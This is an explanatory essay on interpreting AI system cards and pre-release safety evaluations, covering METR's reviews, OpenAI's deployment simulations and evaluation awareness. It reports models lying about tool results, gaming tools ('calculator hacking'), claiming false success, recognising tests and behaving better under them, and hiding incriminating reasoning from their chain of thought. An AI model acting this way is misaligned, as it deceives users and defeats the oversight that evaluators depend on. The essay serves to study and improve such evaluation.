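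Detail about methods lets readers decide for themselves how much to discount a result. In its April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a score of 97.6% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The answers are proofs, and Anthropic used three AI models to judge them, including Mythos Preview itself and another Anthropic model. Anthropic pointed out the possible bias and counted the lowest of the three scores. It also reported that the third judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions. Readers can tell that the score holds up fairly well against the concern about bias only because Anthropic described the judging.

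Cards also contain mistakes. Two days after publishing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected three sections in which figures showing Fable's results were labeled "Mythos". It also corrected the effort level reported for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. A buyer using the first version could have attributed a Fable score to Mythos.

### Selection, omission and comparison

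A developer can report every number accurately and still affect how safe a model looks by choosing what to test. On single harmful requests, Mythos Preview responded harmlessly 97.84% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, 99.27%. Nearly all of the difference came from a new category on illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Anthropic added the category even though it made the newer model look worse, but readers can't see which categories a developer considered and left out.

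Sometimes a developer names a test and withholds the result. In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google did this repeatedly in its brief card for Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 contains several cases too. A reported result can also be incomplete, which is harder to notice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 card reports how often the model seemed to recognise a test but offers little on how much this changed its behaviour, which readers need to know to correct for it.

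Comparing cards from different developers is harder still. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages, about 476,000 words that would take more than 30 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Developers report anywhere from a handful to dozens of quantitative tests. Some write mostly about capabilities, while others give much more space to safety or the decision to release. Even when two cards include the same benchmark, they may use different versions, subsets of tasks, tools or effort settings. Elon Musk's xAI had not published an extensive card until Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

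Free Systems' website *Model Cards* condenses 28 cards from nine developers into a trading-card format so that users can compare models and look for gaps in what developers report. Nine of the 28 are from OpenAI, seven are from Anthropic, and xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have one each. The summaries are much shorter than the originals, but they cannot include results from tests that a developer did not run.

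Developers also differ in how closely the model they tested matches the product they sell. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) generally uses that model's safety results as a proxy for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same weights with more computation in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could matter. It also collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, though most of the results in the card come from offline tests. A buyer who compares the safety of GPT-5.5 Pro with that of Fable may be comparing results inferred from GPT-5.5 with results measured on Fable itself.

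An outside body can avoid part of this problem by putting the same question to several developers, as METR did with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. It does not compare the products they sell, so it can't replace the missing comparison between system cards.

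### The "Impressions" section of April 2026

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tried to record some of what people learn about a model by using it. Anthropic had decided against a general release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, and offered it only to partners working on defence. Anthropic explains that the public usually forms its picture of a model largely from everyday conversations and from outputs that users share. Most people could not try this model, so Anthropic added a 20-page section called "Impressions", the first such section in any of its cards, based on observations from staff in a variety of roles.

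For part of its account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model access to staff discussions about it on Slack, the company's internal chat, and asked it to describe its own patterns of behaviour. Different instances gave consistent answers, which Anthropic then summarised, so the reader gets a summary of the model's summary of what staff had written. Anthropic warns that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories", and one instance did describe itself neatly, as "a sharp collaborator with strong opinions and a compression habit".

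Many users had noticed Mythos Preview's strong opinions. It deferred less than earlier models and was less likely to give way when someone disagreed, sometimes to the point of overconfidence. It wrote densely, in shorthand, and referred to things the reader did not know. Some staff found this quick to read, like a note from a very competent colleague, but others struggled to understand it. The model could usually fix the problem when asked, but then slipped back. It also often used the word "wedge" and Commonwealth spellings.

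Staff compared Mythos Preview's advice in ordinary chat to a trusted friend's. It responded to an emotional message by acknowledging the feeling and asking what kind of support the person wanted, while Opus 4.6 tended to give numbered advice under bold headings. Mythos Preview also tended to wind conversations down before the user expected, even when it appeared engaged in the topic. When one user pointed this out, the model ended its reply mid-sentence and, when asked, said it had done so on purpose.

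The observations about programming are the most useful to a buyer. Early testers could leave the model to work on a task for many hours, some for the first time with any model. But when people worked with it interactively, the benefits were "less clear", and some found it too slow. Its mistakes had also become subtler, so they took longer to check, and several engineers said the bottleneck was now their own ability to verify its work. The staff who keep Anthropic's services running found it very fast at locating what had broken, but they would not leave it unsupervised on a live system because it often mistook correlation for causation and settled on a single root cause.

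Anthropic tells readers to take all this as "illustrative" and not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations elsewhere in the card. It adds that even confident statements in the section reflect a particular person and context, and might not hold in another setting.

### Whether impressions deserve the lower rank

There are good reasons for the warning. Staff supplied excerpts because they were striking or amusing, so nobody can tell how typical they are. The testers worked for the developer and generally knew which model they were using. Anecdotes are also easy to misattribute, even for the company's own staff. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the section because Opus 4.6 had written it, not Mythos Preview. These problems make it risky to infer a model's character from a few quotations.

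However, some of the evidence under this label isn't anecdotal. Anthropic connected each of several models to a second instance of itself and recorded 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. With Mythos Preview, 55% of the conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish, which fits the staff's impression that the model handled endings oddly. Anthropic also gave models their constitution, which states how they should behave, and asked whether they endorsed it. Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence in all 25 samples, while Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of its responses. Anthropic counted these answers as carefully as many of its formal results, though how much they reveal about a model is a separate problem.

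Anthropic also treats users' judgements inconsistently, as evidence of how dangerous a model is but as illustration of what it is like to work with. In the alignment chapter of the same card, casual reports from staff appear under the heading "Primary behavioral evidence". Anthropic put an internal survey in the chapter on catastrophic risk, with its evidence on whether the model could automate AI research. The trials for Mythos 5.2 also relied partly on opinion. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but nobody observed them working without it.

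Interactive users complained that Mythos Preview was slow, which affects how a buyer should read its formal results. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives each programming task a fixed time limit. Anthropic then ran a corrected version with four-hour limits, roughly four times as long, and the score rose to 92.1%. Some of the gain came from the corrections and some presumably from the extra time. The longer limit is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but it removes most of the penalty for slowness. A company whose programmers wait for each answer should give the users' complaint at least as much weight as the extra ten points.

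It makes more sense to rank these observations by the claim they have to support than by the chapter they appear in. One transcript is enough to show that the model can deliberately stop mid-sentence, but the remark that it "frequently" confuses correlation with causation needs a count. Without one, the remark is only a reason to test for that fault. In a third-party evaluation mentioned in the same section, Mythos Preview made false claims of success significantly less often than Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. That result supports a comparison between the two models far better than any number of favourable comments would.

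The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no "Impressions" section. The public could use Fable by then, so the original reason for writing one no longer applied. Some of the same material appears elsewhere, including in a subsection on reports from pilot use, another on the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and a set of character traits scored in the automated audit. Impressions also appear in the company's announcements. The introduction to Anthropic's launch post for the November models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), states that testers found the new models clearer communicators than their predecessors. The remark comes without the warning about context that a similar one would have had in April.

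### METR's review of a risk report

A system card describes one or two models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue for conclusions about the danger from all of its current models. An outsider can check whether a report presents its evidence fairly and whether that evidence supports the conclusion, which it may not do even when presented fairly. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that an earlier report on Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

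Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment in eight linked claims. The third is that severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive (present in nearly all circumstances) is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic describes what each line shows as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than the combined claim.

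Evidence can add up in this way only if the four lines would not all miss the same fault. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a hidden fault is as likely as not, and that each line of evidence always looks reassuring when there is no fault and does so one time in three when there is. If the lines are independent, a faulty model gets past all four with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, and the reader's estimate of the chance of a fault should fall to about 1.2%. If a fault that gets past one line gets past them all, the other three add nothing, and the estimate should fall only to 25%. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists some possible reasons the lines might miss the same fault, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

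METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. They reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

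How long a low rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its training gave it reliable dispositions, there is some reason to trust a successor trained the same way, but if it is safe because it could not do much harm even if it tried, the argument weakens with the next improvement in capability. Anthropic released stronger models in September and November, so a company that had read only the word "low" in the August report would have been relying on a rating whose main justification was already changing.

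METR also said that it was not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. A reviewer's agreement is informative only if the reviewer would probably have disagreed had the facts been worse, and METR was not sure that it would have. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. As a sceptical reader would have expected, these gave METR a less favourable view of the company's monitoring than the public evidence supported.

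### Evaluators inside the company

Until autumn 2026, evaluators mostly saw what developers chose to give them, sometimes before it was final. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had to review two versions of a section of another Anthropic report, and expected the public text to change again. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the six received company hardware and a place to work, and can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team.

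OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ in what evaluators can see and what the developer can do to their reports.

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Developer's rights over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal risk report only | Could veto it or redact any part, and made no redactions |
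| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Can require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's six staff | Allows them more limited rights to publish |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

When outside evaluators get closer access to a developer's data, the public can be left with less evidence it can check. On November 5 METR published two assessments for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other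 AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but to accept the conclusions they have to trust METR's judgement of material they will never see, much as they have to trust Anthropic about the contents of a system card.

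The second assessment shows that this trust can be justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR works from the same evidence as Anthropic and agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and disputes the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had still not reached the threshold.

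Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would treat some ties of this kind as conflicts of interest. Gyges wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR has since published two disagreements with the company. These show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but not that it could compel the company to change anything. METR works at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal authority that a bank examiner has.

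### What presence adds to a document

A report covers only the questions its writers thought of. An evaluator with continuing access can ask follow-up questions and choose which records to examine instead of relying on the company's selection. This helps with selection bias, the hardest problem for readers of system cards. By drawing twenty incidents at random from a log, the evaluator can begin to see what is usual, which isn't possible with twenty incidents chosen by the developer.

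Staying also lets an evaluator compare a written procedure with what people do when a deadline is close. Amodei's proposal covers training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, and a system card can describe a training run only afterwards. Someone present during the run may hear about a problem before anyone has decided what it means. This matters because, as METR says of the redacted material, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain. A published report usually presents one interpretation, but an evaluator who was there may know how strong the others were.

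People who work beside a team for months may come to share its assumptions, and six people cannot follow everything that happens in a large company. They also see the model mainly as Anthropic's staff use it, while customers get it with different instructions, tools and safeguards. Some of what they learn, such as which internal assurances they can rely on, may be tacit in Polanyi's sense and hard to write down even where Anthropic would allow it. For a company choosing a model, a specific disagreement like the one over the early-warning threshold is probably more useful than a general endorsement, because it identifies a claim in the developer's documents that someone with access to the evidence did not accept.

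## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

Developers write system cards before the public has used a model, so a buyer has to read the test results in them as forecasts. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which its researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened once the models were in use. The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT.

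### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
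5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

Because the conversations come from real users, common requests are also common in the sample, which is often not true of benchmarks. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment, and about 200,000 from each of the other three deployments. Another AI model graded the conversations for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. The sample leaves out business accounts,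 the programming interface and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about how the model behaves in products that other companies build on it.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of difficult prompts, mostly real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was that each new model would misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

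### What the simulation got right

A developer deciding on a release wants to know at least whether a fault will become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three successor models, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties. No model failed any of the prompts about extremism, so the test could not show a change, even though the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without the ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller lead. For the 14 smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance, with eight and nine correct.

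The simulation also predicted a large rise in lying about tools, where a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207, about three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because some faults are common in every model and others are rare in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates.

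### What it got wrong

The results did not support the study's main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would predict better than an assumption of no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. But it was slightly worse on average (p = 0.66) on the team's chosen score, which measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. Fabricated facts worsened its score the most. The simulation forecast that they would fall from GPT-5.2's 268 cases per 100,000 replies to 127, but the real rate was 322.

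The simulation did beat the difficult prompts on the same score (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at its results. The advantage was less clear with the forecasts registered before release (p = 0.13).

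The method does best where a rate changes a lot. For GPT-5.4, its forecast was closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. But nobody knows before release which categories will change. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. A large predicted change would have given a developer some reason to investigate, but not much reason to rely on the prediction.

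The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 showed it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

Williams and colleagues describe such misses by their multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

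error = max(forecast/real, real/forecast)

Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Subtracting the rates is misleading because it makes this error look smaller than the one for concealing uncertainty. The calculator hacking forecast was too low by 33.5 cases per 100,000 replies, while the forecast for concealing uncertainty was too high by 92 (339 against 247). But the second forecast was off by only a factor of 1.4, so a developer who had planned for it would have been roughly prepared. For calculator hacking, assuming no change would have given an error of a factor of 3.2.

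Most forecasts were much better than this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. If a fault occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would be either 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000.

### Where the errors came from

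A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This replay has the right model and the right conversations, so apart from chance, any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the environment. The two parts multiply:

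forecast/real = (forecast/replay) × (replay/real)

The first ratio shows the effect of changed conversations, and the second shows the effect of an unrealistic environment. These effects can partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight of the 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the right weights on different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, and improving an environment is probably easier than predicting what users will ask next year.

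Some uncertainty would remain even then, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. This was partly because OpenAI updated system prompts. The team thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations instead of conversations from a long period.

Tool use is harder to test before release because an AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and websites it used last month may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had a second AI model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Without extra resources for this second model, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave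 the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

OpenAI now uses the method in release decisions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

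There is less evidence on how well the audit finds new faults. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in this period, and they later found that the audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real traffic found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new fault occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

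### When a model recognises a test

Conversations from real users also have the advantage of not looking like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. To look for it, evaluators can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. They can also search more broadly for what OpenAI calls metagaming, reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

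Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The chain of thought mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The chain of thought contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

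These measures can differ greatly for the same test. The classifier recognised every SWE-bench transcript as a test, apparently from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. But the model never remarked in its reasoning that SWE-bench was testing its alignment. Recognition probably matters less in coding tests than in honesty tests, because a model that recognises a coding test still has to write working code, whereas in an honesty test it can give the answer that looks honest.

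Many of the real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. People who ask a model trick questions may therefore give it the same cues as a formal test.

System cards have reported evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, since at least 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025) reported clear signs of it in the model's reasoning in 9% of 830 audit transcripts, even after Anthropic had filtered out less realistic scenarios. In three scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime, Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for these, explaining that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison,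 2025). Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that awareness was hiding urgent problems, partly because a similar model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had behaved well in actual use.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported awareness of being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts for Claude Sonnet 5 and called the level "concerningly high". Anthropic had changed its scenarios since the Haiku card, so the two percentages are not evidence that awareness had fallen. Most of the cases involved extreme scenarios, and Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. It also used probes, which measure activity inside the model associated with concepts such as being tested or monitored. The probes could distinguish real coding sessions from fully invented scenarios, but not from scenarios based on real sessions. Asking the model afterwards how realistic a session seemed gave a different pattern, so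 neither measure is conclusive. Anthropic thinks that building scenarios from real transcripts makes them more realistic, but notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcripts to use.

### What a good score is then worth

Suppose a scenario exposes a deceptive model nine times in ten, and an honest model always passes. Someone who first thought both kinds equally likely should lower the chance of deception from 50% to about 9% after seeing a pass. Now suppose that a deceptive model recognises the scenario as a test 99% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, but is still exposed nine times in ten when it doesn't. It will pass 99.1% of the time, so a pass is almost worthless as evidence and lowers the chance of deception only from 50% to 49.8%.

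A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well in it. OpenAI found high rates of both metagaming and misbehaviour in several tests of its o3 model. Evaluators can therefore still learn something from a failure in a test the model recognised, although a model may treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction.

Evaluators could manage without the 6% of transcripts in which a model writes down its suspicions, but setting them aside would not remove every case, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts a model to falsify logs, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

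Later models have made it harder to determine whether tests before release predict behaviour after it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Apollo Research tested Astra and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

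Simulated traffic is more useful here because the model is unlikely to behave differently on it than on real traffic. But the match in the table comes from GPT-5.2 replaying conversations from its own deployment, and ordinary chat contains few opportunities for serious sabotage. A good result supports a claim about ordinary conversations, but evaluators still need a way to test dangerous ones.

### Forecasts without private logs

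Outside evaluators usually can't get recent user conversations, so OpenAI's researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public set of conversations, to forecast how often five OpenAI models would show particular faults. The forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing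 would give 50%. An evaluator could use such forecasts to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to predict how many complaints a company will get. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations came from models that did not have the fault.

About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

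Public conversations can also be used to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an open-source version of Anthropic's automated audit, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may be evidence of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare dangers. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge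 may favour OpenAI models, though GPT-5.4 and the older o3 ranked the 15 models almost identically.

An outside evaluator can carry out the first four steps of deployment simulation with public data, but the fifth requires real traffic after release, so all the evidence that WildChat works comes from OpenAI and concerns OpenAI's models. WildChat may work less well for other developers because its conversations were with ChatGPT. A company that already runs an AI product is in a better position because, if its customers have agreed, it can replay its own logs through a candidate model with its own system prompt and check the forecast after switching to that model.

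### Stress tests and frequency estimates

The difficult prompts were poor forecasts partly because OpenAI had designed them as stress tests, which put a model in situations where it is likely to fail. The results for GPT-5.4 show that the failure rate in such a test reveals little about the failure rate in use.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Real cases per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
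| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

Sexual content was the most common of these faults in real use, but the model failed test prompts about it less often than prompts about harassment or violence. It failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as requests for help with fraud, yet in real use it went wrong on such requests about once in 9,000 replies. No single conversion factor would turn the middle column into the last one. Test and real failure rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in real use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

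A stress test is still the better tool for some purposes. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including it, whereas a stress test can look for it directly. The average failure rate also matters less when someone is attacking the model, because an attacker will keep using whichever prompt works.

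Anthropic similarly warns that the scores from its automated audit depend on which scenarios the audit includes, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic also had another Claude model review a draft of the Sonnet 5 assessment. The reviewer noted that, according to internal discussions, most of the behaviours the audit flagged had appeared only under adversarial pressure and not in response to harmless prompts. The draft had left this out. From such a result, a company can learn what a determined user could probably get the model to do, but not how often its own customers will encounter the fault.

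## How users and product teams test a model by using it

Most people who choose a model test it by typing their own prompts and reading the answers, since they can't replay a million old conversations through it. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, defended this approach in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). She said that each conversation is "very predictive of other interactions", and that thousands of slightly altered questions might be less relevant than "a hundred really well-selected questions". The official transcript attributes these remarks to Askell, though at least one copy credits them to Chris Olah, an Anthropic colleague who appeared later in the episode.

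### A hundred well-chosen questions

Part of the argument is ordinary statistics. Suppose a test has 5,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 20 questions 250 times. If rewordings of the same question usually get the same result, with a correlation of 0.8, the 5,000 answers say as much about the model's general success rate as

5,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.8) ≈ 25

unrelated questions would. A hundred different questions carry four times as much information and halve the standard error. However, a good benchmark doesn't consist of rewordings, so this counts only against bad ones.

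It also helps to choose each question based on the answers so far. If a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right, a correct answer tells evaluators little. In the standard theory of test design, the information in a question is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer, so a question with a 50% chance provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance. The method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), by Hofmann and colleagues, re-estimates a model's ability after every answer and then picks the most informative question left. It ranked models more accurately than the alternatives at every sample size in the comparison. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the method to six safety benchmarks and recovers most of the full ranking with a fairly small number of questions.

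These results support choosing questions well, but the software chooses them using difficulty estimates fitted to many models' answers, while a person typing questions has only a hunch. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, also warns that informative questions alone do not make a score reliable. Researchers have to record every selection and check what it leaves out, which few people do while chatting.

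Testers can find things in conversation that a fixed list of questions misses. Askell describes probing the model, changing the message, and checking how the response changes. When she simply asks for a poem about the sun, she gets something short, rhyming and bland, but the poems are much better when she writes a long prompt urging the model to be fully creative. A test with one prompt per item would have recorded only the bland poem. Some faults appear only in the second turn. A model may correctly name three baseball teams in a region, then give in when the user wrongly says that one of them has moved.

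Follow-up questions can also test a model's explanation of its mistake. Askell sometimes asks the model what instruction would have prevented the mistake, then tries it in a fresh conversation. The instruction doesn't always work, and the model's explanation is only a guess until she tests it.

Someone who reads whole answers can also notice a fault they weren't looking for, such as a condescending tone in an answer about tax, whereas a scoring rule covers only what its designer thought of. But readers also miss faults. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded answers for fluency and length, the same qualities that led them to miss errors.

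Askell offered no test of her claim that one conversation predicts others. The claim is plausible for traits that appear in nearly every answer, like the dense shorthand Anthropic's staff noticed in Mythos Preview, but it can't hold for faults that don't appear in most conversations.

### How many conversations it takes

If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is

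1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
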